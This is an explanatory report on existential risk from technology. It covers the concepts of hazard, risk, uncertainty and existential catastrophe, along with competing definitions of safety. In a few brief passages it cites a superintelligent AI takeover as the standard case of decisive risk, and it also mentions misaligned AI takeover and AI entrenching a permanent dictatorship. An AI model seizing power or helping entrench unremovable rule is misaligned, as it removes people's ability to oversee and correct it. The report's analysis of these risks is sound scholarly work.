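# Existential Risk from Technology: What Risk and Safety Mean, and How a Technology Is Judged Safe

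## What is a risk?

Existential risk from technology is the risk that something people build or release will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that causes humanity's premature extinction or destroys most of the value its future could have had. Nuclear weapons, particle colliders, engineered organisms and advanced artificial intelligence have all raised this concern, though the evidence for it varies widely among them. Engineers and regulators have long judged dangerous machines by running tests, recording failures, calculating probabilities and setting out arguments for why a plant or an aircraft may operate. Most of these methods developed around accidents that leave survivors, who can find out what went wrong and change the design, whereas any lessons from an existential catastrophe would come too late to use.

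Some of the disagreement about these technologies comes from using the word "risk" in different senses. An engineer who puts the risk of a reactor at one in a million is giving a probability, while a neighbour who calls the reactor itself a risk means that it is a possible source of harm.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely the harm is. Risk also takes the likelihood into account. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth. The paper expresses this loosely as risk = hazard / safeguards. More safeguards can make the risk as small as anyone likes, but never zero while the hazard remains. Awareness is also a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole in the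 road around the corner runs less risk than one who does not.

Two international standards bodies wrote ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. In this definition, the probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm. If the hazard is the ocean, these are how often you sail, whether a storm comes, and whether there are lifeboats. The French word "risque" also covers what English speakers call a hazard, according to *risk* (2013), an entry in the online technical vocabulary Electropedia.

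### Five senses of one word

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, listed five common technical meanings. He gives the same list, with smoking as his main example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007):

1. An unwanted event that may or may not occur. Lung cancer is a risk that smokers face.
2. The cause of such an event. Smoking is a health risk. (An engineer would say "hazard".)
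3. The probability of the event. The risk that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%.
4. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by some measure of severity, often the number of deaths. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 200 people is, in this sense, a risk of 0.2 deaths.
5. The fact that someone decides with known probabilities. Decision theorists call this a decision "under risk", as opposed to one "under uncertainty".

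Expected harm is the meaning of risk that has most influenced how engineers and officials judge technology. Hansson dates its arrival in risk analysis to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an American report on nuclear power plants also known as WASH-1400, and he reports that some risk analysts now accept no other meaning of risk. But *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter on safety vocabulary, credits the idea to a 1711 paper by Abraham de Moivre. Most of the problems with expected harm arise because it is an average.

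Managers use the word even more broadly. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the standard numbered ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. A product that sells far better than its maker forecast falls under the definition. This suits a company planning its year, but it is awkward for a technology that could kill strangers, because the risk depends on whose objectives are considered. A firm that does not count strangers' lives among its objectives could record a fatal accident only as legal and financial losses to itself.

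Unless otherwise noted, the rest of this report uses "risk" in the broad sense of what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

That broad meaning comes from Kaplan and Garrick, who objected to letting one number stand for a risk. Anyone who analyses a risk, they argued, is answering three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each thing that can happen is a scenario, s. Give it a probability p and a measure of damage x, and the result is a triplet, (s, p, x). The risk R is the whole set:

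R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

An invented chemical plant shows how this works. Suppose that at most one of three accidents can happen there in any year.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Deaths | Chance per year of at least that many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.10101 |
| Fire | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.00101 |
| Explosion | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.00001 |

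The last column is a running total of the probabilities, starting from the bottom row. Plotting it against the number of deaths gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. The expected harm is 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.12 deaths a year. The fire and the explosion each contribute 0.01, although a small town could recover from ten deaths and might not survive a thousand. Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as probability times consequence for this reason. The formula equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap, and they think these are "clearly not the same thing at all". In their view, the risk is the whole curve, and the average is only one fact about it.

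Damage can also be measured in more than one quantity. For a shipment of spent nuclear fuel by train, Kaplan and Garrick tabulate the probability that at least a given number of people receive at least a given dose of radiation. The risk is then a surface instead of a curve. Deaths, injuries, lost money and ruined land can each have an axis.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that an analyst can list only some of the infinitely many possible scenarios, and that the ones to worry about are those nobody thought of. This objection applies to any such list. Kaplan and Garrick accepted it and made two replies. First, they proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The evidence is that nothing in this category has happened in all the years of experience so far, since otherwise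 it would already be on the list. This method is still taught, for instance in TU Delft's online textbook *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*. Second, they argued that every alternative to a reactor also has unlisted scenarios, so the gap cannot count against reactors in particular.

Both replies work better for old technologies than for new ones. Thousands of years of combined operation provide some evidence about the scenarios grouped under "other". A machine that nobody has switched on has no such record, so the estimate stays close to the analyst's first guess. The unlisted scenarios also cancel out between two options only if they are about equally likely and equally bad for both. That assumption may be tolerable when comparing two familiar kinds of power station, but it is hard to defend when deciding whether to release a new organism.

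### Knight's distinction

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He was trying to explain why firms make profits when perfect competition should remove them. A firm can insure against a loss with a measurable probability, as The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics' *Frank Hyneman Knight* explains, so such a loss cannot be the source of profit. Knight wrote that measurable uncertainty is so different from the other kind that it "is not in effect an uncertainty at all".

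Hansson's fifth sense draws the same distinction, but he doubts that it is very sharp. In his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that people know probabilities for certain only in textbook cases with fair dice and fair coins. Calling a real decision one "under risk" therefore simplifies it, often usefully. In practice, probability estimates differ in how much they may still change. The failure rate of a component with a long, well-documented service history will probably stay the same, while an expert's estimate for a new type of component may change.

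Most of what people call existential risk would be uncertainty rather than risk in Knight's terms. The phrase "existential risk" is too well established to change, but using it does not imply that anyone knows the probability.

Everyday speech distinguishes risk from uncertainty in yet another way. Hansson gives the example of a walker who cannot tell whether a grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain, but she runs no risk of poisoning, because the species has no poison. Kaplan and Garrick conclude instead that risk is relative to the observer and depends on what the observer knows. Their example is a man in Los Angeles who did not know that other people had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have laughed if you had asked him whether it was risky to reach in. By their reasoning, the walker does run a risk until somebody tells her that grass snakes are not poisonous. The disagreement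 matters for any experiment whose danger depends on laws of nature that are already fixed, because the disaster is then either possible or impossible, and the only uncertainty is in what people know.

### Frequency and degree of belief

People have long disagreed about what a probability is. Some take it to be a frequency, the share of repeated trials in which something happens. Others take it to be a degree of belief, how confident someone is, or ought to be, given what they know. Kaplan and Garrick thought both schools were right about different things, and they used frequencies to calibrate degrees of belief. To believe something with probability 0.632 is to be as confident of it as you would be that a blindfolded draw from a well-mixed basket of coupons, numbered from 1 to 1,000, will produce a number no higher than 632. You can use the same scale to say how confident you are about an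 event that happens only once, such as tomorrow's horse race.

Definitions of risk differ in how they treat likelihood. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* refers to the frequency of accidents and the severity of the harm, which makes sense for an industry with accidents to count. ISO 31000 lets the user determine likelihood objectively or subjectively.

The probability of an event that has never happened can only be a degree of belief. Its observed frequency is zero, but a new technology with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of disaster would probably also go ten years without one. Strict frequentists decline to give a number at all. An article from the Mises Institute argues for this position, limiting probability to trials that people can repeat. Engineers can partly get around the problem. A reactor of a new design has never melted down, but its pumps and valves are of types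 that have failed many times, and an analyst can combine those failure rates into an estimate for the whole reactor. The estimate still depends on the analyst's belief that the rates were combined correctly, including any assumption that the parts fail independently.

A degree of belief need not be arbitrary. Kaplan and Garrick quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two reasoners with exactly the same knowledge must assign the same probability. This standard is hard to meet because real experts never share all their knowledge, and where evidence is thin, the probabilities they assign depend mostly on their starting assumptions.

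The two readings also help to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Chance uncertainty comes from variation in the world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Suppose one coin is fair and a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, but you have no evidence about which. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both coins. Over 10,000 tosses, the fair coin will land heads about 5,000 times, and the trick coin will land heads either every time or never. One toss is enough to learn how the trick coin will always land, but the fair coin's next toss remains uncertain however many times you have tossed it.

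Kaplan and Garrick built this into a fuller version of their definition. Instead of giving each scenario a single probability, the analyst draws a curve p(φ) over the scenario's possible frequencies φ. A wide curve means a lot of epistemic uncertainty. The average frequency, ∫ φ p(φ) dφ, is the probability that the scenario occurs on the next trial. The risk becomes a family of curves, and the analyst can say, for example, "we are 90% confident that accidents with a hundred or more deaths happen less than once in 10,000 years".

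### Two technologies with the same average

Suppose technology A kills exactly one person every year. Technology B has a 1 in 8 billion chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive, and otherwise kills nobody. B's expected harm is 8 billion deaths multiplied by 1 in 8 billion, or one death a year, so A and B are equal risks if risk is measured as expected harm. If a lottery chooses A's victim, each person's chance of dying is also the same under both technologies, 1 in 8 billion a year, but under B either everyone dies together or nobody does.

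Economists who study investments often measure risk by the standard deviation, which describes how far outcomes typically lie from their average. For A it is zero. For B it is the square root of 8 billion, or about 89,000 deaths, which is an odd figure because B kills either everyone or no one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a better test, which Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz proposed in 1970: a change increases risk if it moves probability from the middle of a distribution to its ends without changing the mean. Making this change to A as far as possible produces B, so B is riskier. Yet over a century, B will almost certainly have the better safety record, because A kills a hundred people while B has only about a 1 in 80 million chance of killing anyone.

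An average is a good guide for an insurer with a million policies, because the good and bad years even out. B's average would only become visible over something like 8 billion years, and after the first bad year there would be no later years to balance it.

The two figures also rest on different kinds of evidence. A's toll can be counted from death certificates, while B's 1 in 8 billion is a degree of belief. Small doubts about that belief can greatly change the expected toll. If an analyst is 99% sure of the figure but allows a 1% chance that the truth is 1 in 8 million, the expected toll is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about eleven deaths a year instead of one.

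Whether the spread should matter morally is open to dispute. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty do. Someone who counts every death equally and minimises the expected number has to prefer the second risk, which has 0.0005 expected deaths against 0.001 for the first. Hansson reports this as a criticism of the method, since it rules out a common and apparently reasonable caution about large disasters. A defender can answer that this caution doubles the expected number of deaths. If spread were the only difference between A and B, a person could consistently be indifferent to it.

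The chance of recovery matters regardless of that argument. Suppose a technology C has a 1 in 4 billion chance each year of killing 4 billion people. Its expected toll is again one death a year, and its spread is of the same order as B's. But half of humanity would survive C's disaster and could rebuild and ban C, while B's would leave nobody, making the loss permanent. Counting deaths misses this difference. Product safety already takes recovery into account: the *Risk Lexicon* from OPSS, Britain's product-safety regulator, describes a scheme that grades injuries partly by whether the victim can recover.

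If B's disaster also prevents F future lives, and those lives count as much as present ones, B's expected loss is 1 + F/(8 billion) lives a year. If F is 800 billion, that is 101 lives a year. A's expected loss hardly changes, because the rest of humanity survives and can still have children. Philosophers disagree about whether people who never come to exist have lost anything. Someone who thinks they haven't would set F to zero, so B's expected loss would remain one life a year, though its disaster would still be irreversible.

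## What makes a risk existential?

A technology could permanently ruin humanity's future without killing everyone. The survivors might be too few or too poor ever to rebuild, or they might live under a government that nobody can remove. Since 2002, philosophers have tried to define existential risk to include these outcomes but exclude disasters from which humanity would recover.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk can be personal, local or global, and either endurable or terminal. A terminal outcome destroys its victims or cripples them permanently. For one person, that could mean death, permanent severe brain injury or a life sentence in prison. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. The bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently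 and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a ten-year Nazi-style Reich as global but endurable risks. Such risks are also called global catastrophic risks, meaning that they threaten severe worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that he set the threshold for existential risk unnecessarily high, so that violence on a planetary scale falls into a lesser class. Bostrom had already said that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that a disaster humanity survives can be terminal for a persecuted people. His categories are based on whether humanity as a whole can recover, so they are a poor measure of how much the victims suffer.

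Bostrom also counted a risk as real if people at the time could not rule it out. Before the first atomic explosion, some scientists involved worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still calls the test the first existential risk that humans created. He would agree with Kaplan and Garrick about the walker and the grass snake.

### Why extinction is too narrow

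In 2013 Bostrom revised his definition. An existential risk now had to threaten either the "premature" extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a drastic and permanent loss of its potential to develop in desirable ways. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions, Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why the word "premature" was needed. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down. If our descendants last as long as physics allows, their extinction will not be a catastrophe that anyone could have prevented.

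The definition also depends on who counts as humanity. Greaves thinks that, from an impartial point of view, it would not be a catastrophe if Homo sapiens slowly evolved into another species, or gave way to other beings with at least our intelligence and capacity for a good life. The same is true if Earth were empty but our descendants were living well on other planets. The best definition limited to extinction is therefore, in her words, "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

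An extinction-only definition leaves out disasters of similar size. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic that permanently reduces the survivors to subsistence, a permanent world dictatorship under which most people live badly, and extreme climate change that greatly and permanently reduces how many people the Earth can support. The definition can also put the catastrophe at the wrong date. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the world for thousands of years with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everybody starves. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of the damage was done when the regime took over.

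### Judging by the outcome or by the odds

Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the example so that humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, it is now unclear whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe. It seems wrong to say that it isn't, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as before. But if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent.

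They solved this by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under this definition, the takeover is a catastrophe as soon as it happens, because it makes a good future much less likely. If humanity later loses its chance of escape, most of the remaining expected value is lost too, which is a second existential catastrophe. If humanity escapes instead, they call that an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

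Greaves compares this with a definition based on actual outcomes, under which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value as what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The definition is simple, but nobody could be certain when an event happened that it met the definition. The day after a dictatorship took over the world, an observer could say only that the takeover was probably an existential catastrophe, and would have to wait for the rest of history to be sure.

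A definition by outcome also counts some innocent acts as existential catastrophes. Suppose you help somebody across the road, and the delay changes who meets whom and which children are born. A century later, one of those people founds a permanent world dictatorship. Greaves finds it a little strange to call your help an existential catastrophe, but not fatal to the definition, since refusing to help was just as likely to end that way and nobody would have had a reason to stop you. The obvious fix is to count only losses that somebody could reasonably have predicted, but that is already close to judging by expected value.

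She writes the expected-value test as an inequality. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

V is value, E(V) is its expected amount before C, and X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The left side is the expected value lost through C. The bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction would destroy, and α is the fraction of that loss that counts as "large". Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

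Calculating an expected value requires probabilities, and people disagree about those. Someone who becomes more pessimistic about the future has not thereby caused a catastrophe. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, the degrees of belief that the available evidence supports, whether or not anyone has worked them out.

The words "if C" cause more trouble. Suppose a dictatorship has taken over the world, and only its inner circle knows that advanced AI has made its rule permanent. Everyone else hopes to overthrow it until they find out. A reasonable person would then expect the future to be much less valuable. So if the definition depends on what people would believe after learning that C has happened, the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks it better to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and the discovery only revealed it. She therefore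 reads "if C" causally, and asks how much worse the future would be if something made C happen, compared with how it was already going to be. The discovery does not make the regime any more permanent, so on this reading it is bad news but not an existential catastrophe. Philosophers call this way of shifting probabilities counterfactual imaging.

Whether an event counts as existential also depends on which date's evidence we use. Imagine that a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. By 2023 the evidence already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened doesn't lower expected value any further. The natural answer is to judge an event by the evidence people had before it.

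Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective chances in mind instead. Greaves takes this option seriously because people talk about historical events as if they had such chances: President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". An objective chance can be high even if nobody has evidence of it, so a secretly permanent regime is not a problem for this reading. But physics, psychology and political science may each give a different chance for the same event, and it is unclear which chance to use. Greaves therefore leans slightly towards evidential probabilities.

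### What "potential" means

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) returned to the older vocabulary, defining existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This definition covers extinction without naming it, because extinction destroys all of that potential. Ord sorts existential catastrophes into those that leave a world without humans, a world that can never regain civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. The destruction need not be complete. Convergence Analysis, a research group that has compared the main definitions, quotes him as including cases with "some remote chance of recovery" and deliberately leaving the exact thresholds vague.

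Ord's definition depends on what "potential" means. If it means the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling destroys none of it, because the best future remains possible. Greaves adds that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Potential could instead mean the value we could expect if humanity followed the best possible course from now on. This reading also fails for dictatorships, which are so bad because the people in charge will not follow that course. Greaves argues that the best reading weights the value of every possible future by its probability, which makes "potential" another word for expected value.

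Her own definition also requires a large loss of expected value, but the loss must be permanent. She adds this condition to exclude a deliberately unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all their lives and dies, after which the world returns to normal. The harm could be as great as that of extinction, but it ends within two centuries, whereas the cases people actually worry about reduce the value of the whole future. Read strictly, the condition brings back the problem of hindsight, because nobody can be certain that a loss will last. It works better as a condition on the forecast, where a risk counts only if the evidence at the time points to a loss spread over the whole future.

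### A takeover that might not last

Suppose a regime takes over the world. On the best evidence, there is a 60% chance that its rule is permanent, which would destroy 90% of the future's value. Otherwise, people overthrow it and recover completely. If the future was worth 100 before the takeover, and extinction would have made it worth 0, its expected value after the takeover is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46, an expected loss of 54%.

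| Test for an existential catastrophe | At the takeover | If the regime proves permanent | If people overthrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction | No | No | No |
| Permanent destruction of most potential | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Loss of over half the future's actual value | 60% likely | Yes | No |
| Loss of over 50% of expected value | Yes | Yes | Yes, then a eucatastrophe |
| Loss of over 90% of expected value | No | No | No |

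The second row is unclear because a 40% chance of recovery is hardly "remote", yet most people would call such a takeover a disaster for humanity's potential. The takeover's classification changes once the outcome is known if the definition is based on outcome, but not if it is based on expected value, which depends on the evidence people had beforehand.

Whether a further drop in the future's expected value counts as a second catastrophe depends on why the odds were 60%. The regime's grip may have been permanent from the start, with people only finding this out later. Their estimate of the future's value then drops from 46 to 10, a loss of 78% of what remained, but on Greaves's causal reading the discovery is not a second catastrophe because it did not cause the loss. Or escape may really have been possible until the regime destroyed the last resistance. That act caused the drop, so with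 a threshold of 50% it is an existential catastrophe in its own right. With a threshold of 90%, neither drop is large enough to count, and the expected value of humanity's future falls from 100 to 10 without an existential catastrophe.

The definition also changes the probabilities experts report. Suppose the chance of such a takeover this century is 10%. The existential risk from it is 6% if defined by actual outcome. If defined by expected value, it is 10% with the lower threshold and zero with the higher one. The expected loss is 5.4% of the future's value in all three cases, so two people may report different existential risks without disagreeing about the world.

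### Vagueness and values

Phil Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, argues that Bostrom's key terms are too vague to settle real cases. For example, it is unclear whether intelligent life has survived if humans die out and chimpanzees do not. A transhumanist, who wants people to use technology to move beyond their present biology, may think humanity fulfils its potential by becoming posthuman, while an anarcho-primitivist may think it does so by going back to hunting and gathering. The word "permanent" is also awkward, because it excludes a collapse that lasts a billion years and then ends.

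Torres also describes two kinds of extinction that existing definitions misclassify. In one, our descendants evolve into a wiser and kinder species, so Homo sapiens disappears but nothing has gone wrong. In the other, superintelligent copies of a religious extremist's mind kill every human and then flourish in space. Our lineage ends, yet intelligent life from Earth survives and may reach its potential. Torres proposes defining the victims as the current population or any future population that we care about.

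Some of this vagueness does little harm. Greaves replies that "a large fraction" should be vague because the concept itself is. According to Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord did not mean "humanity" to exclude other animals or the successors of Homo sapiens. But the 54% takeover shows that a case people care about can depend on a vague threshold, so anyone who publishes a probability should also state the threshold. No threshold will settle the argument between the transhumanist and the primitivist, who disagree about what is good. Torres's own proposal has the same problem, because people care about different future populations.

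That disagreement is the main complaint of *Democratising Risk* (2021), in which Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the field's dominant approach rests on transhumanist, utilitarian and longtermist values that few people share, and that its definitions build those values in. Bostrom's 2002 paper offers some support for this. One of its four classes of existential disaster, called "crunches", covers any future in which human life goes on but humanity can never become posthuman, even if people are peaceful and content. Ord likewise counts an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress as an existential catastrophe, provided that humanity's potential far exceeds its present state.

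Greaves answers that people talk about existential catastrophes because they would be so bad, so we should expect the definition to be evaluative. Researchers can then describe particular events, such as a permanent dictatorship, in neutral terms and study how likely they are. This answers the charge that the values are hidden, as long as authors state them. But it gives no reason to accept those values, and a public that rejects them could fairly ask for separate figures for extinction, collapse and the other outcomes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves recommend saying "extinction risk" when referring to extinction.

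Some people doubt that extinction would be so bad. On a person-affecting view of ethics, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, which leaves out people who never come to exist. Greaves says only that it is less clear what such views imply about extinction. Other doubters give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, or think that the harm humans do to animals outweighs the good in human lives.

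The inequality doesn't work on these views because it uses extinction as its benchmark. If extinction would be only a small loss, the right side is small and fairly ordinary disasters count as existential. If extinction would make the world better, the right side is negative and even an event that changes nothing counts. Greaves accepts that people who hold such views would need another benchmark. She expects them to still find the concept useful, because a technologically enforced world dictatorship would be terrible for the people living under it, whatever one thinks about extinction.

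### Catastrophes without a date

Most examples of existential catastrophe are sudden events. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the risk of such an event decisive, with a takeover by a superintelligent AI system as the standard case. She contrasts decisive risks with accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, insecurity and lost trust, gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

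Definitions that test one event at a time can miss losses that accumulate. Suppose that twenty separate setbacks each permanently remove 5% of the remaining expected value. No single setback comes near a 50% threshold, but together they remove 64%. If each setback came from a different company's product, all twenty companies could truthfully say that their product had caused no existential catastrophe. You could treat the whole series as one long event, but somebody would have to notice that it is a series. The version of Greaves's definition that uses objective chances handles the problem more neatly, because it compares the future's expected value at two dates, regardless of which event caused the difference.

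Ord's definition also covers slow catastrophes. In the passages that Convergence Analysis quotes, he dates a catastrophe from the point of no return. If emissions this century made a climate disaster unavoidable, the existential catastrophe would count as happening this century, even if its worst effects came much later.

### What a claim of safety must exclude

A developer who claims that a technology poses no existential risk must show that it will not cause human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a bad political order that nobody can undo. Estimates of deaths are not enough to show this. Bostrom points out that even if some people survived the immediate effects of an all-out nuclear war, civilisation might collapse, and nobody knows whether humans living under Stone Age conditions would last. The claim must also cover harm that comes after the developer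 has withdrawn the technology, if that harm became unavoidable while the technology was in use.

In *Better Futures*, Will MacAskill (2025) argues that a world that avoids extinction and takeover by misaligned AI could still fall far short of what is possible, and that making good futures better deserves attention of its own. By his reckoning, a lasting loss of a tenth of the future's value would be enormous, but it is not an existential catastrophe under any of the definitions above.

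The claim also has to be right the first time. Bostrom describes the usual approach to danger as seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience. People learned to handle epidemics, car crashes and chemical accidents this way, over many disasters. After extinction, nobody is left to learn from the mistake. After a permanent collapse, survivors may be able to investigate what went wrong, but they have no industry left to redesign. Under a permanent dictatorship, the people who understand the mistake have no power to correct it.

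People can still learn from smaller accidents and near misses if they hear about them. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped depth charges as warning shots near the Soviet submarine B-59. Its captain could not reach Moscow by radio and did not know whether war had begun. He ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. Ord writes that on the other three submarines in the group, those two men's consent would have been enough to fire. B-59 happened to carry the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. The episode became public only decades later.

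Even disasters that millions of people remember eventually stop motivating governments to prepare. In an interview about COVID-19, quoted in Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), Ord said that trial and error works only while people "can still feel the sting of the last error", which may last a couple of election cycles or sometimes a few generations. After that, governments find it hard to keep paying for defences. The 1918 influenza killed people on a far larger scale than COVID-19, yet a century later countries still fumbled their response to the milder disease, which experts had predicted.

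## What does it mean to call a technology safe?

Anyone who promises that a technology will not cause an existential catastrophe has named a harm but has not defined "safe". Safety professionals do not agree on a definition. Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2025), in *What is safety?*, asked 518 people in North America, most of them in construction, utilities, or oil and gas, and found no shared definition. The respondents were volunteers, so they may not represent their industries, but people who volunteer to define safety have probably thought about it more than most.

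### No harm, low risk and tolerable risk

The strictest definition of safety is the absence of harm. In his 1985 book on aviation, *Safety Is No Accident*, William Tench wrote that safety is "by definition the absence of accidents". If this refers only to the past, an airline with worn-out aircraft is safe until its first crash. Almost nothing is safe if it refers to what can happen, since people have accidents even at home. There are a few exceptions, as a grass snake cannot poison anyone, and an experiment is safe in this absolute sense if the laws of nature rule out the disaster people fear.

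Most people use "safe" to mean that the risk is low. The US Supreme Court has written that "safe" is not the equivalent of "risk free". Several well-known definitions set the limit at the level of risk people will accept. In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), William Lowrance called a thing safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, defines it as a state in which the risks of aviation are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level".

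A risk can be tolerable without being low. Suppose a heart operation kills three patients in ten, but anyone who refuses it will die within a month. Most patients would accept the risk, yet nobody would call the operation safe. If somebody then invents a low-risk pill that works just as well, the risk of the operation becomes intolerable, even though the operation itself has not changed. If "safe" meant "tolerably risky", the operation would have been safe until the pill was invented, and a company could make a dangerous product safer by finding a more valuable use for it. It is clearer to call a technology safe only when its risk is low, and to say separately whether the benefits justify a higher risk.

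### Does safety also require knowledge?

In *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006), Niklas Möller, Hansson and Martin Peterson argued that safety requires low epistemic uncertainty as well as low probability and low severity of harm. They added this third condition because probability and severity are estimates, and a person who relies on a poor estimate is less safe than one who relies on a good one.

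The risk researcher Terje Aven replied in 2009 that safety is still the opposite of risk, provided that risk is defined to include uncertainty about the consequences. Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves already includes that uncertainty. The Society for Risk Analysis also calls safety "the antonym of risk" in its 2018 glossary, which Raheemy and colleagues quote.

Suppose a factory can buy either of two emergency valves. A failure of either would do the same harm, and the best estimate for each is one failure in 10,000 uses. The old valve has failed 100 times in a million recorded uses. If future uses resemble past ones, its true failure rate is very probably between 0.8 and 1.2 in 10,000. Nobody has built the new valve yet, and its estimate comes from an untested computer model.

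| Concept of safety | Verdict on the valves |
|---|---|
| No harm has happened | Only the new valve is safe |
| No harm can happen | Neither is safe |
| Low probability and severity, on the best estimate | Equally safe |
| Tolerable risk, with the limit applied to the best estimate | Both safe or both unsafe |
| Low probability, severity and uncertainty (Möller, Hansson and Peterson) | The old valve is safer |
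| The opposite of a risk that includes uncertainty (Aven) | The old valve is safer |

The last two rows match, so Aven and his opponents differ mainly over which word should cover the uncertainty. Both sides would object to an engineer who reported only "1 in 10,000" for each valve.

A Bayesian, who expresses all ignorance as probability, would say instead that the engineer has the wrong probability of failure. As with the 1 in 8 billion for technology B, a small doubt makes a large difference. A 5% chance that the new valve really fails once in 100 uses raises the probability that it fails on its next use to about 6 in 10,000. The new valve is then less safe on the ordinary low-risk view, and no third condition is needed.

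But the figure of 1 in 10,000 may already include all such allowances. For example, the engineer might be 90% sure that the new valve fails once in 100,000 uses, and think there is a 10% chance that it fails 91 times in 100,000. The two valves are then equally likely to fail on the next use. Over 10,000 uses, however, the old valve has a 63% chance of failing at least once and the new one only 19%, because most of the new valve's expected failures fall in the unlikely case where its failure rate is high. For a device whose first failure would end the world, the uncertain valve would therefore be the better choice.

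That result depends on trusting the 90% and the 10%, and such figures are hard to justify for a valve that nobody has built. Researchers have proposed describing this kind of ignorance with a range of probabilities or a curve like Kaplan and Garrick's, but they have not agreed on a method. The case for a separate condition is strongest when the concern is that something is missing from the model, because an analyst cannot easily give a probability to a failure she has not thought of.

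Möller, Hansson and Peterson also distinguish objective from subjective safety. Objective safety depends only on the facts, and subjective safety is a person's belief that they are safe. The man with the rattlesnake in his mailbox had only subjective safety. In *Analysing Safety*, Möller (2005) argued that a strictly objective concept is unattainable because every evaluation of a risk is an estimate. He proposed an intersubjective concept, based on the best judgement that informed people can reach together.

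Informed people can still be wrong about safety. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) point to the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose safety assessments before operation were badly mistaken. It would be odd to say that these systems were safe until the accidents changed the experts' minds. Passengers and neighbours want objective safety, but the most anyone can honestly claim to have established is intersubjective safety.

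### Designing for the unknown

Engineers often guard against dangers whose probability they do not know. In his thesis *Safety and decision-making* (2006), Möller argued that risk reduction alone cannot explain common principles of safe engineering, which also reduce uncertainty. His later thesis, *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009), lists 24 such principles. Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) describes four that engineers use in many fields.

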